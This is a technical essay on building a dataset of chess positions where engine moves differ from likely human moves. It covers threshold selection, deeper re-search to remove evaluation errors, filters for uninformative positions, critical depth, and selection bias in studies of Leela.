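The best minimum gap may depend on the limit on human probability, so the builder should vary both. Four values of each give 16 combinations. If the human-like model assigns the engine's move a 1% probability, even a small gap might be interesting, but the model is also more likely to be wrong at such low probabilities.

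With 100 positions per range, the estimates are rough. A result of 20 out of 100 has a 95% margin of error of about ±8 points, so the 40,000 positions in the first range could contain about 5,000 to 11,000 real disagreements. Checking 400 positions instead would halve the margin. Since the largest range contributes most of the uncertainty in the total, it makes sense to check more positions there.

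Experts will also disagree with each other. When two titled players in Press and Golubev's study judged the same pair of explanations, they preferred the same one only 63% of the time. Deciding whether a position is strategic may be easier, but at least two people should still judge each position independently, without seeing the gap or the human probability. Otherwise they may call a position strategic because its numbers look convincing.

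Once the builder has chosen a threshold, they should measure its precision on a second sample. If they picked the best of 16 combinations on the first sample, part of its success is likely to be luck, and its precision on new positions will probably be lower.

### What a gap is worth to a person

An advantage is worth less to a player who can't convert it into a win. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, compared Lichess players rated about 1500 with Stockfish limited to the same level. From positions with equal expected scores, the human players scored an average of about 0.08 points less per game, where a win is worth one point.

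In Keren's results, this shortfall generally grows with the advantage, so it affects the move gap. A constant shortfall would lower the value of both moves equally and hardly change the gap. At moves 15 and 30, the people gained about half as much as the engine from the same improvement in the position. When the expected score at move 30 rose from 0.55 to 0.75, the engine's actual average rose 24 percentage points, from 0.57 to 0.81, while the people's rose 12 points, from 0.52 to 0.64. At move 15, the engine gained 14 points and the people gained 7.

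These figures come from weak players, and grandmasters would presumably lose less of the advantage. The comparison also involves a limited engine, so it doesn't show how much a gap measured by full-strength Stockfish would shrink. Even so, a 1500-rated player may gain considerably less than 10 points from a 10-point gap.

A builder could estimate this from the Lichess games that already have Stockfish evaluations. For each rating band, the builder would calculate how often players go on to win or draw from each evaluation, and use that curve in place of the Lichess formula. The move gap and expected loss would then be closer to what the moves are worth to those players. The curve would still be an average, so it would treat winning a piece and starting a ten-move regrouping plan as equal when they have the same evaluation, even though the plan is much harder to follow through.

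A builder looking for machine knowledge shouldn't use the adjusted gap to exclude positions. A plan may gain a 1500-rated player very little because the player doesn't know how to continue it, and that missing knowledge may be what the dataset is meant to find. It is better to store both gaps, using the engine's gap to select positions and the adjusted gap to judge which would help a player of a given rating.

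## Checking the engine's preference with deeper search

The first pass is quick, so its evaluations contain errors. An error that overrates the engine's move or underrates the popular human move makes the gap look larger and the position more likely to pass the threshold. Keeping the positions with the largest measured gaps therefore tends to select for large errors of this kind. The pipeline searches the remaining positions again, for much longer, to remove these errors.

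Professional players face the same problem when they prepare for a game. They look for surprising moves that an engine rates highly, and some of those high ratings are errors. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) quotes an account of one such case from the 2004 world championship match. Vladimir Kramnik had prepared a line that his engine evaluated as winning, but according to the account, deeper analysis showed that Peter Leko's mating attack would beat Kramnik's passed pawn, and Leko won the game.

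### Why the largest gaps shrink

A simple model shows how much a measured gap is worth. Let g be the true gap and m the measured one, so that the error is m − g. Suppose true gaps follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ. Suppose errors also follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, with a standard deviation of σ, and don't depend on the true gap. For a given m, the probability of each possible g is then proportional to:

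exp(−g² / 2τ²) × exp(−(m − g)² / 2σ²)

The left-hand factor is largest for small true gaps, which are the most common. The right-hand factor is largest when the true gap is close to the measured one. Their product is another normal distribution, so its average lies at its peak, where g/τ² = (m − g)/σ². Solving for g gives:

average true gap = m × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If true gaps have a standard deviation of 3 points and errors have one of 4, true gaps account for 9/25 of the variance in measured gaps, and a measured gap of 10 points corresponds to a true gap of only 3.6 points on average. If the errors' standard deviation is 1 point, the average true gap is 9 points.

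| Standard deviation of errors | Average true gap when the measured gap is 10 | Chance that the true gap is at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 3.6 | 28% |
| 2 points | 6.9 | 88% |
| 1 point | 9.0 | Practically 100% |

A builder can estimate σ roughly by searching a random sample of positions for a very long time and comparing the results with the first pass. The variance of the measured gaps is τ² + σ², so the builder can then solve for τ. If the standard deviation is 5 points for the measured gaps and 4 for the errors, it is √(25 − 16) = 3 points for the true gaps.

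The model assumes that the builder picked the two moves before seeing any evaluations. But the engine's move is picked for having the highest evaluation, so that evaluation tends to be too high. Suppose five moves are equally good, each evaluation has an error of 3 points, and the human-like model's favourite is one of the five at random. The measured gap will average about 3.5 points, although the true gap is zero.

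Real gaps are also skewed. In most positions the engine's move and the popular move are about equally good, and in a few the difference is large. Suppose 98% of positions have no gap and 2% have a gap of 10 points, with errors of 4 points as before. Among positions that measure exactly 10, about 32% have the full gap and the rest have none. Their average true gap is 3.2, close to the 3.6 from the normal model, but no single position has a gap near that size. Multiplying every measured gap by 0.36 would roughly correct the average, but finding the third of these positions worth keeping requires a new measurement.

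The dataset should report the gap from the deeper search, because the first threshold favoured positions whose gaps the original search had overestimated. If the builder applies a threshold to the new gaps as well, some overestimation will return, though much less if the deeper search has smaller errors.

### What a second pass does to precision

Large errors matter so much because real disagreements are rare. Suppose that 1% of a million positions are real disagreements, and that the first pass catches 90% of these but also accepts 2% of the others. A false alarm rate of 2% sounds low, but it applies to 990,000 positions and produces 19,800 false alarms, more than twice the number of real disagreements found. Now suppose that a second pass keeps 95% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones:

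| Stage | Real disagreements | Other positions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| After the first pass | 9,000 | 19,800 | 31% |
| After the second pass | 8,550 | 990 | 90% |

The second pass uses the same kind of imperfect test, but nearly a third of the positions it checks are real disagreements. The final precision depends heavily on the share of real disagreements among the original million positions. If that share were only 0.1%, the same two passes would end with a precision of 46%.

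The 90% figure also depends on the second pass keeping 5% of the false alarms, whatever their cause. But some causes affect both passes. For example, an engine may misjudge a type of blocked position however long it searches. Suppose a fifth of the 19,800 false alarms have such a cause. The second pass then keeps all of these and 5% of the rest, which leaves 4,752 false positions instead of 990 and lowers precision from 90% to 64%.

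Errors in the human-like model are an especially common reason for both the first search and the deeper one to keep a position wrongly. If Maia-3 gives the engine's move a 2% probability when 30% of players would find it, a deeper search will confirm that the move is good and keep the position. Deeper search can correct only the engine's evaluation, so the calibration tests described earlier have to address errors in the human-like model.

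### The procedure

The second pass combines several checks:

1. **Consult a tablebase where one applies.** Tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings. These positions can skip the remaining steps.
2. **Search the position again with a larger node budget.** The builder should clear the engine's stored results first, or the new search will reuse parts of the old one. If the engine now prefers a third move, that move becomes the candidate, and the builder has to look up its human probability.
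3. **Search the engine's move and the human-like model's move separately, with equal budgets.** The difference between the two evaluations is the new gap.
4. **Repeat the comparison at several budgets.** The engine's move must stay ahead by the minimum gap each time. Budgets of 2.5, 10 and 40 million nodes would be one possible series.
5. **Compare the same two moves with an engine of a different type.** For a collection built with Stockfish, this would normally be Leela.
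6. **Play the position out.** The engine plays games against itself from the positions after each move, and the builder compares the results.

Each pass costs more per position than the one before, so the builder may want to play out games for only a sample.

Requiring the gap to hold at several search budgets is stricter than testing only the final figure. A gap that goes from 12 points to 9 and then 8 is probably settling. One that goes from 12 to 6 and then 5.2 passes a 5-point threshold at every budget tested, but might fail at the next. The builder can search positions like the second at that larger budget or label them as uncertain.

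When a tablebase applies, the gap can only be 0, 50 or 100 points, because every position is a win, a draw or a loss. Many apparent disagreements will vanish, because the true gap is zero when both moves win, even if the engine's move wins faster.

### Giving both moves a fair search

Engines save time by spending little search on moves that look bad, which is sensible for choosing a move but makes comparisons between moves unreliable. Leela gives such moves few visits. Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, which stops examining a move once it finds a reply that keeps the move from beating the best one so far. This gives only an upper limit on the rejected move's value, but the dataset builder needs to know how much worse the move is.

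Plaskett's puzzle, a famous chess problem composed by Gijs van Breukelen in 1970, is an extreme example of this. It is named after James Plaskett, the English grandmaster who showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, where only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White starts with a series of checks and, on the third move, lets the black king capture a knight. The sacrifice looks hopeless because White is already behind in material. The solution also includes underpromotions, in which a pawn becomes a piece other than a queen.

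In *Chess AI* (2021), Maharaj, Polson and Turk gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14. After 77 seconds, at depth 30, it evaluated the position at −284 centipawns for White and did not list the winning move among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it ranked the winning move first, at +399 centipawns. Under the Lichess formula, White's win probability rose from 26% to 81%. At depth 39, the winning move was about 57 percentage points ahead of the second-best move.

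Van Breukelen's original has a flaw that lets Black escape the mate, although White still wins. Maharaj and colleagues therefore also tested a corrected version, in which White forces checkmate in 15 moves. Stockfish reached a nominal depth of 37 before finding the mate, even though the mate is only 30 plies deep. They attribute the delay to late move reduction, in which the engine sorts moves by how promising they look and searches the later ones less deeply. The knight sacrifice probably comes near the end of the list, because other moves leave White with more material.

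Leela didn't find the mate in the corrected puzzle after searching 60 million nodes. The researchers estimate that this was 34 times the computing power Stockfish used, after adjusting for what each engine gets in a fair match. Leela's policy gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4% and another move 15.8%. The search widened this gap, spending 92.5% of its nodes on the other move and 7.4%, or about 4.4 million, on the winning one.

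Leela found the mate after 5.5 million nodes when the researchers played the winning first move for it. Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same position. If Leela had searched the two first moves separately with 5.5 million nodes each, it would presumably have found the mate with 11 million in total, less than a fifth of the node budget in its failed search. This method requires knowing which moves to compare, but the builder of a disagreement dataset already has two candidates. The comparison is easy to set up because engines accept a command that restricts the search to chosen first moves.

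Grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson reported a similar result in a 2021 study of blocked endgames, which Zahavy and colleagues describe. Leela failed on some positions after searching a million nodes, often because it had explored the right move too little. Considering several of its top moves, instead of only the first, improved the results.

In a position like Plaskett's puzzle, the quick search may miss the winning move and agree with the human-like model on a bad one, in which case the position never reaches the second pass. A builder can estimate how often this happens by searching a random sample of the rejected positions more deeply. In the base-rate example, the first pass rejected 971,200 positions, including 1,000 real disagreements. A sample of 5,000 would contain only about five of those disagreements, so the estimate will be rough unless the sample is large.

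### How much search is enough

One hard puzzle can't show what search budget suits a whole dataset. *Diversifying AI* gives broader evidence by testing Stockfish 15 and AlphaZero on five sets of difficult positions, with short and long searches. Stockfish had 2 or 20 minutes per move on 16 processor threads, and AlphaZero had 1 million or 100 million simulations. Each simulation follows one line and normally adds one position to the search.

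| Test set | Positions | Stockfish 15, 2 minutes | Stockfish 15, 20 minutes | AlphaZero, 1 million | AlphaZero, 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 1,088 | 98.3% | 99.5% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Hard Lichess puzzles | 560 | 99.0% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 93.7% |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 79.6% | 87.6% | 32.4% | 66.0% |
| Penrose set | 53 | 42.3% | 56.6% | 40.9% | 45.3% |
| Challenge set | 15 | 46.7% | 51.3% | 28.9% | 30.0% |

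According to the study's text, the engines lost 5 to 10% on the three hardest sets with shorter searches. Its figures vary more than that. For example, Stockfish 15 lost 14 percentage points on the Penrose set.

The Lichess row is the most encouraging for a dataset builder. The researchers took these puzzles from the 20,000 with the highest difficulty ratings and kept only ones that Stockfish 15 had failed to solve within 10,000 nodes. With two minutes per move, it solved 99% of them. A moderately long search can therefore correct nearly all the errors of a very short one when the answer is tactical. The test slightly favors Stockfish because Lichess used Stockfish to verify the solutions, so an error that the engine makes at every search limit would count as a correct answer.

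Computer chess enthusiasts collected the Talkchess positions as examples that were difficult for engines. AlphaZero's score on them doubled with 100 times as many simulations, and Stockfish was still improving after two minutes. Such positions are rare in ordinary games but may be more common among positions with the largest measured gaps, where engine errors are concentrated.

According to *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Lichess re-analysed promising positions from its games with 40 million Stockfish nodes before turning them into puzzles. It built a collection of millions of puzzles this way, so a search of that size is feasible for the positions that remain after a first pass.

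The right search budget also depends on the engine version, and Stockfish 14 and 15 are several versions behind Stockfish 18. To measure how quickly the current engine's best move stops changing, a builder can search a few thousand surviving positions for as long as is practical and record the best move at every depth. For each depth, the builder then counts the positions where that move differs from the one at the next depth, and those where it differs from the final one.

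The comparison with the final move is more useful for setting the budget. Suppose, using invented figures, that the best move changes in 10% of positions between depths 20 and 21. Some of these changes will reverse at depth 22, and others will be between moves of equal value. If only 3% of the moves at depth 20 are at least 5 points worse than the final choice, depth 20 may be good enough for most purposes. Changes between moves within a point or two of each other hardly matter, so the builder should not count them.

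Search time grows with each extra ply, but not at a fixed rate. In Plaskett's puzzle, reaching depth 39 took 14 times as long as reaching depth 30, an average increase of about 34% per ply. The increase may be quite different in other positions.

### The dispute over node counts

An engine's playing strength is a poor guide to how many nodes it should search, as a dispute over *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* shows. The paper found contradictory evaluations in Leela at 400 nodes and also tested budgets of up to 1,600. A chess player objected that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman with so few nodes. In one of the paper's examples, Leela evaluated a position and its mirror image differently. The critic's own copy of Leela found the same winning rook move in both after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds.

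The researchers replied that an outside test had put a 2021 version of Leela at roughly 3000 Elo with 100 nodes and 3300 with 1,000. Some of Leela's contributors had also told them that newer versions were probably superhuman with as few as 20 nodes. The study had found similar inconsistencies in Stockfish, which searched 80,000 nodes in the version with a neural network and 4 million in the older version without one. After a private discussion with one of the researchers, the critic accepted that Leela was almost certainly superhuman with a few hundred nodes.

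An engine can beat every human on average and still misjudge a particular position, and a few more seconds of search may correct the error. A dataset builder who selects extreme gaps from millions of evaluations will collect many of these misjudgements. Trusting the engine's judgement of a selected position therefore requires searching many more nodes than superhuman play does.

The researchers also mentioned that quadrupling the nodes halved one kind of inconsistency, between the evaluations before and after a recommended move. If this continued, going from 400 nodes to about 1.6 million would reduce such inconsistencies by a factor of 64. That is a long extrapolation from one fourfold increase, and the Stockfish results suggest that some inconsistencies would remain. Even when the two evaluations agree, both can be wrong.

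### Errors that more search doesn't fix

The Penrose set shows that an engine's error can persist even after a long search. It includes many fortresses, which are positions where the stronger side can't break through and the weaker side can't make progress either. Sometimes a wall of pawns blocks the board, so an extra queen or several extra bishops make no difference. People often recognise these positions as draws because they can see that neither side can make progress. An engine may examine millions of harmless moves and still evaluate the position as winning.

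In most of these positions the task was to estimate the result rather than find a move. Stockfish 15 got it right in just over half of them after 20 minutes. The positions were composed or selected to confuse engines, so this is weak evidence of its usual error rate, but the same fault could easily create false disagreements. Suppose the engine chooses a line that wins a rook but leads to a fortress, while most people choose a simpler line that keeps some winning chances. The engine may make the same mistake at every search budget.

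Zahavy and colleagues also retrained a smaller-scale version of AlphaZero, starting half of its training games from the test positions without giving it the answers. Its score on the Penrose set rose from 3.6% to 96.2%. When trained on only some of the positions, it scored 88.2% when tested on variations of them, but 11.8% when tested on a different kind of Penrose position. The original failures were therefore largely due to a lack of experience with such positions, and a million simulations of search had not compensated for it.

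Another engine may not have the same gap in its experience. *Diversifying AI* mainly studies a single AlphaZero network that plays as a team of up to ten players. An extra input selects the player, and training rewards most of the players for reaching different positions from the others. With 100 million simulations per player, the team's main player solved 68.4% of the Talkchess positions, and 84.2% were solved by at least one of the ten. A rule that chose among the players' answers without knowing the solution got 77.6% right.

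On the Lichess puzzles, a group of different players also solved more than one player did in the same number of repeated searches. A repeated search mostly makes the same mistakes, so agreement between two different players is better evidence than agreement between two runs of the same one. Agreement between two engines with different search methods should be better still, though they may share some errors, as their modest scores on fortresses suggest.

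Endgame tablebases allow a direct comparison of two engines with the truth. Sadmine, Husna and Müller, in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, ran Stockfish 15.1 and Leela on endings with three to five pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of the winning positions and 1.67% of the drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. The averages conceal large differences between endings:

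| Ending | Correct result | Positions | Stockfish mistakes | Leela mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against a lone king | Win | 18,081 | 0.1% | 0.96% |
| Rook against pawn | Win | 1,110,806 | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Queen against rook | Draw | 49,184 | 9.6% | 4.6% |
| Queen and rook against pawn | Win | 931,942 | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Bishop and knight against pawn | Draw | 410,661 | 7.5% | 3.55% |

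Neither engine is better in every ending, which supports using both. The rates are weak evidence of how a normal Stockfish search would perform, because the researchers set Stockfish to a rating of 2850, the highest its strength setting offered but far below its full strength. They also refer to its "policy", but Stockfish has no policy output, so its moves presumably came from a minimal search. The positions include every legal arrangement of the pieces (or a 1% sample with five pieces), and many would never occur in a game.

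The researchers then let both engines search up to 400 nodes in four groups of four-piece positions. Mistakes became much less common and the difference between the engines narrowed, although Leela stayed ahead.

Some of the mistakes Stockfish makes without search differ from human ones. With a queen and rook against a single pawn, it failed to keep the win in 2,388 positions. Black's last pawn was under attack in 87% of these, compared with 57.5% of the positions where Stockfish chose correctly. Sadmine and colleagues note that human players usually take such a pawn. If taking it wins and the engine plays something else, a human-like model might correctly predict the capture, and the pipeline would record a disagreement in which the human move is right. A tablebase would show which moves keep the win.

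With more pieces on the board, playing out games is the closest substitute. This can expose a fortress, because the game ends in a draw if the engine can't convert its advantage. Schut and colleagues used self-play similarly to check AlphaZero's evaluations. But the results are noisy. If half the games are draws, 100 independent games from each move measure the gap between the moves with a 95% margin of about ±10 percentage points, and 400 games reduce this to ±5. The games must also differ from one another. Since the same engine plays both sides, an idea it always misses won't appear in any of the games.

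### Critical depth

The re-search also gives the critical depth without extra computation. This is the search depth at which Stockfish first selects the move it selects at the end of its longest search. If Stockfish starts with a natural capture, switches to a quiet move at depth 18 and keeps that move to the end, the critical depth is 18.

The creative-puzzle studies use critical depth to measure how counter-intuitive a move is. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* tested it against other measures on a small set of positions that the researchers had labelled counter-intuitive or not. They ranked the positions by each measure and scored the rankings by average precision. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.5 on the 41 positions held back for testing. Critical depth scored 0.74. Measuring the same event in nodes scored 0.66, and in time 0.60. The difference between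 the move's evaluation in a shallow and a deep search scored 0.32.

With 41 positions, the order of the better measures could easily be due to chance. Depth still did well enough to become the main part of the study's score, and Selkee and colleagues use the same formula:

score = 0.8 × (critical depth / 50) − 0.1 × (value of captured piece / 9)

Critical depth is at most 50, and pieces have their usual values, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A position counts as counter-intuitive if its score is above 0.1. On a sample of Lichess puzzles, the score had a correlation of 0.34 with difficulty ratings, so it reflects some of what people find hard but misses much of it.

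Critical depth is another way to separate learned knowledge from calculation in a disagreement dataset. A move that Stockfish chooses at depth 1 probably requires little calculation, while one it chooses only at depth 25 probably depends on a long sequence of moves.

A low critical depth doesn't prove learned knowledge. Maharaj and colleagues explain that Stockfish's developers trained its evaluation network to predict the results of moderately deep searches. The network can therefore supply in one step what an older version had to calculate. A newer Stockfish may find the same move at a lower depth, so critical depths from different versions aren't comparable.

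The definition also doesn't account for what happens between the first discovery and the end of the search. Suppose Stockfish chooses a move at depth 6, drops it at depth 10 and returns to it for good at depth 24. The move's critical depth is 6, although Stockfish didn't settle on it until depth 24. A builder should store both numbers. A large gap between them suggests that the move looked attractive at first, then seemed to fail, and needed deeper calculation to justify.

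A high critical depth doesn't show that a move contains a new idea either. The generated puzzles made difficult by pointless checks scored high because the checks delayed the engine. Plaskett's puzzle is a clearer example. Stockfish 14 needed a nominal depth of 37 to solve the corrected version, but a person had composed the original half a century earlier, and another had solved it without a computer.

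The first pass also limits which critical depths can appear. If it searches to depth 12 and keeps the move Stockfish prefers there, that move's critical depth can't be above 12. Higher values appear only when the longer search switches to another move. A collection may therefore have few high values mainly because the first pass was shallow, rather than because deep calculation rarely separates engines from people. To measure how often it does, the builder would need to run the long search on a random sample of positions, including those the first pass rejected.

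## Removing positions that carry no useful information

A position can pass the deeper search and still be useless. Even if the engine's move is the best one and the human-like model correctly predicts that few people would play it, the choice may make no practical difference, or every strong player may already know the answer. Most filters for these cases need little extra computation because they use numbers the pipeline has already stored.

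| Type of position | Rule for removing it | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|
| Game already decided | The popular human move keeps a win probability of at least 90%, or the engine's move leaves 10% or less | Technique for finishing won games and resisting in lost ones |
| Draw with many adequate moves | The engine's move leaves about 50%, and at least four other moves are within 2 points of it | Traps, where most moves draw but the popular one loses |
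| Two orders of the same moves | The lines after the two moves reach an identical position | Move orders that limit the opponent's options |
| Known endgame | Seven pieces or fewer | Endings with an exact answer that people can't explain |
| Short forced win | The engine's line forces checkmate or wins at least a knight within five plies | Unfamiliar tactical patterns |
| Near-duplicate | The pawns and the engine's move are the same, and at most one piece stands elsewhere | Evidence of how often an idea occurs |

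These cut-offs are untested starting points, and a builder should adjust them after checking samples. Before running either model, the builder can remove positions with only one legal move.

### Decided games and short wins

The minimum move gap removes most but not all decided games. Under the Lichess formula, a player who falls from +1250 to +600 centipawns loses about 9 percentage points of win probability. That exceeds a 5-point threshold, so the filter keeps the position even though the player is still six pawns ahead.

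People also have good reasons to choose different moves from the engine in such positions. Schut and colleagues observe that players with an advantage often simplify the game to win quickly and with little risk. AlphaZero's training gave it no reward for finishing sooner, so it sometimes picks a slow win. A person who trades queens in a winning position when the engine would not may still understand the position well.

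Short forced wins are a problem because the human-like model doesn't search. Evidence from Leela suggests that a network without search can handle them badly. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's policy network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Of the 8,648 such "forgotten puzzles" they studied closely, 45.6% ended in checkmate, and about half of those were mates in two.

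Many club players would find a mate in two by checking the forcing moves. If Leela's policy can miss one, Maia's presumably can too, so a low probability from Maia is weak evidence that people would miss it. Removing short wins therefore removes many positions where Maia mispredicts people, along with the ordinary tactics. It may also remove a few wins with patterns that people do overlook.

### Draws and different goals

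Two drawn positions mentioned earlier, where AlphaZero played Rd1 and g4, show why draws need care. In the Rd1 position, the grandmaster looked for a winning plan and found none. Several moves held the draw, so AlphaZero's choice among them reveals little. None of Schut and colleagues' filters covered this case.

AlphaZero forced the draw at once with g4. The grandmaster preferred a move such as Qd2, which also draws with best play but leaves White with a difficult defence. Black would run no risk and might still win, so the grandmaster considered g4 the worst of the drawing moves in practical terms.

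AlphaZero and the grandmaster both evaluated the position as a draw. AlphaZero assumes an equally strong opponent and values all drawing moves the same, while the grandmaster wanted to give a human opponent chances to go wrong. The disagreement comes from different goals, so it doesn't show that the grandmaster lacked any knowledge. A human-like model would probably give AlphaZero's move, g4, a very low probability, so a rule based only on probability would collect the position as a striking example.

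A minimum gap would remove both positions, but it would not remove a trap, where 20 moves draw and the move most people choose loses. A trap can be worth keeping, but its lesson is to avoid the popular move, and the engine's move is just one of 20 ways to do that. The builder should label the position as a trap so that nobody later treats the engine's move as the only correct answer.

Attitudes to risk can differ too. In another puzzle, AlphaZero kept the queens on the board and moved its own to a1, relying on a tactical resource two moves later to stop Black's attack. The grandmaster chose a different move and admitted that keeping the queens on would have been worrying. A player who can't calculate the attack to the end may be right to avoid it, even if the engine evaluates the safer move as slightly worse.

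One possible test is to play games from the position after the engine's move and from the position after the popular move, with the human-like model playing both sides at the same rating. If the popular move scores at least as well as the engine's, it may be the better practical choice at that level. The test is rough because a model without search may make mistakes that people wouldn't. A poor result for the engine's move could also mean that players don't know how to follow it up, so the result should be a label and not a reason to remove the position.

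### Move orders, endgames and near-duplicates

Suppose the engine would castle and then move a rook, while the human-like model would move the rook and then castle. The two models choose different moves, but the same position arises two moves later. To find these cases, the builder follows the principal variation after each move for about eight plies and checks whether the two lines share a position. The pieces, the side to move, and the castling and en passant rights must all match.

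If the two lines reach the same position, a large gap between the moves' evaluations is suspicious. Stockfish's evaluation of a move comes from the end of its principal variation, so the two evaluations should be nearly the same. A gap of 6 points would suggest that the engine had searched the shared position to different depths. Searching that position once and using the result for both moves should remove the gap.

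The match has to be exact. In the AlphaZero puzzle where White provokes Black into playing h6, the bishop can reach e3 directly or indirectly, and the resulting positions differ only in where that pawn stands. The later queen sacrifice depends on the pawn's placement, so a filter that ignored a one-pawn difference would remove one of the best examples in the study.

Schut and colleagues manually removed endgame positions with theoretically known solutions, such as those in a tablebase. They called these positions trivial, which is reasonable for a study of new concepts, but people may not understand a solution just because it is in a tablebase. For example, a tablebase can show that only one rook move wins without giving a reason that a player could use in other positions.

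It would be better to move these endings into a separate part of the dataset. They are the only positions where the builder can look up the exact result of every move, so the builder can also use them to test the rest of the pipeline. The builder can run both engine passes with the tablebase switched off and count how many of the surviving disagreements are false. The result may not carry over to positions with more pieces, but it measures the engine's errors without relying on another engine.

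Taking one position per game removes most near-duplicates. Some remain because different games can share an opening or pawn structure. Before comparing positions, the builder should flip the board and swap the colours whenever Black is to move, so that White is always to move. This loses nothing that matters to a network like Leela, whose input already shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, as Jenner and colleagues explain.

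A million positions make about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare one by one. Grouping the positions by pawn structure first limits the comparisons to pairs within the same group. If two similar positions have different best moves, the builder should keep both, because the small difference between them may explain the engine's choice.

### Separating tactics from long-term judgement

Many of the remaining positions will still depend on a tactic, perhaps a long one. Someone studying long-term plans would want to separate these from the rest, but no automatic rule does this cleanly.

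The quickest method is to keep only quiet positions, which Press and Golubev used as the end points of their lines. A strict version requires that the player to move is not in check and has no captures. But strategic decisions often arise when a capture is possible but wrong. The Qc1 position would fail the strict rule because White can capture on h5. A looser version would probably keep that position, since it rejects only positions where a check or capture wins material at once.

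The builder can instead look at when material changes along the principal variation. After every ply, the builder adds up each side's pieces using the usual values, and records the first change that the other side doesn't cancel within two plies. An early change suggests a tactic, and no change for 12 plies suggests a long-term plan.

The two-ply allowance is meant to keep ordinary exchanges from being counted as tactics. In one of the grandmaster puzzles, White could sacrifice a bishop on h7 or play the quiet pawn move f3. The grandmaster chose the sacrifice, which leads only to a draw. According to Schut and colleagues, f3 keeps the advantage. In AlphaZero's line after f3, White takes a knight with a bishop on ply 5 and Black recaptures immediately. A rule that counted every capture would classify this line as a tactic, although the grandmaster described AlphaZero's play as completely positional.

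The length of the line also affects whether a position counts as tactical or long-term. In AlphaZero's published line after Qc1, the first capture comes on ply 13, so the position counts as long-term under a 12-ply limit but might count as tactical under a 16-ply one.

A more serious weakness is that the principal variation leaves out tactics that the opponent avoids. The main line after the bishop move to g5 contains one exchange of knights and no captures after that. The queen sacrifice appears only in a side line, where Black replies differently. The material rule would label the position long-term, even though White's plan depends partly on that sacrifice. Checking the lines after the opponent's second- and third-best replies would catch some of these tactics but would require more search.

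Keeping both kinds of position and labelling them is probably the best default, since users can still filter by label. Some labels will be wrong, and some positions need both labels. In one puzzle, for example, White offers a knight on c5 and regains the material within two moves, but the tactic is meant to stop Black from taking control of the centre with a pawn.

A builder can measure how often the labels are wrong by testing them on positions that people have already sorted. The Strategic Test Suite has about 100 positions for each of 15 themes, such as open files and knight outposts, and Lichess puzzles supply many tactical positions. If the material rule labelled a third of the strategic positions as tactical, users would know not to rely on it for fine distinctions.

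### How filters shape the findings

Every filter changes the mix of positions, so findings from a dataset partly reflect how the builder selected it. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, the first move and the opponent's reply land on the same square, compared with 47% of the 900,000 puzzles they started with. This often happens because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The percentages imply that their filters kept about 4.4% of the puzzles with this pattern and 0.8% of the others. The researchers hadn't set out to collect sacrifices. They suspect that these puzzles are especially difficult for Little Demon 2.

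The evidence that Leela looks ahead was weaker in the other 17% of puzzles, and one result was reversed. That result concerned an attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares. In the full set, cutting this head's connection between the landing squares of the solver's first two moves did more damage than cutting its other 4,095 connections together, but in the puzzles where the first move and the reply land on different squares, cutting the other connections did more damage.

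Reporting such groups separately lets readers reweight them. Suppose an effect is 2 in the puzzles with the shared square and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.83 in the selected puzzles but would be 1.47 with the original mix. Reweighting can't correct for other differences between the selected puzzles and the ones the filters removed.

An online exchange between one of the Jenner researchers and a critic raised the question of whether filtering with a weak model is adversarial selection. The critic had tested Leela on other hard puzzles and doubted that it did much deliberate calculation. The researcher replied that Leela might have got some of the first moves right by luck because they looked natural. The filter is meant to prevent this by discarding puzzles that a weak network can solve. The critic had considered such a filter but expected people to object that he had picked puzzles networks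 are bad at and then shown that bigger networks are bad at them too.

Their views ended up fairly similar. The researcher agreed that the study covered a narrow range of puzzles and that look-ahead might account for only a small part of Leela's strength. The filtered set is enough to show that Leela looks ahead in some positions, but filtering would undermine any claim about how often it does.

If the builder of a disagreement dataset keeps only positions where humans have less than a 5% probability of playing the engine's move, the selection itself produces the finding that people rarely play that move. The selection also makes the human-like model's errors more common in the dataset, so a new model could look better than Maia-3 on it without being better at predicting human moves in general.

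Two follow-up studies from 2025 looked at different selections of puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The attention head described above mattered most when only the first move and the reply shared a square. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had much effect. Some results also depended on whether checkmate was near.

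Sandmann and colleagues applied the Jenner filters to the forgotten puzzles, which Leela gets wrong. Leela still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker. A simple classifier could predict the solver's second move from the network's activations up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Sacrifices occurred in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network preferred a quiet move to the solution. The researchers attribute this largely to a learned preference for safe play in the last layers. When they adjusted the network's activations to weaken that preference, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

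The Jenner study used only puzzles that Leela solves, so it left out positions where the network looks ahead and still plays the wrong move. These positions are a reason not to use Leela's policy as the engine when building a dataset. If the policy prefers a quiet move to a winning sacrifice, the mistake could look like a deep strategic idea such as Qc1. Leela finds the right moves in these puzzles with enough search.

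### Auditing the result

To find out how well the filters work, strong players must examine a random sample of the positions that remain. They should see both moves and the engine's lines but otherwise work blind, as when choosing a threshold. They decide whether the engine's move is clearly better and whether the position shows something that a player at the chosen rating could miss. If either answer is no, they record which type of uninformative position it is.

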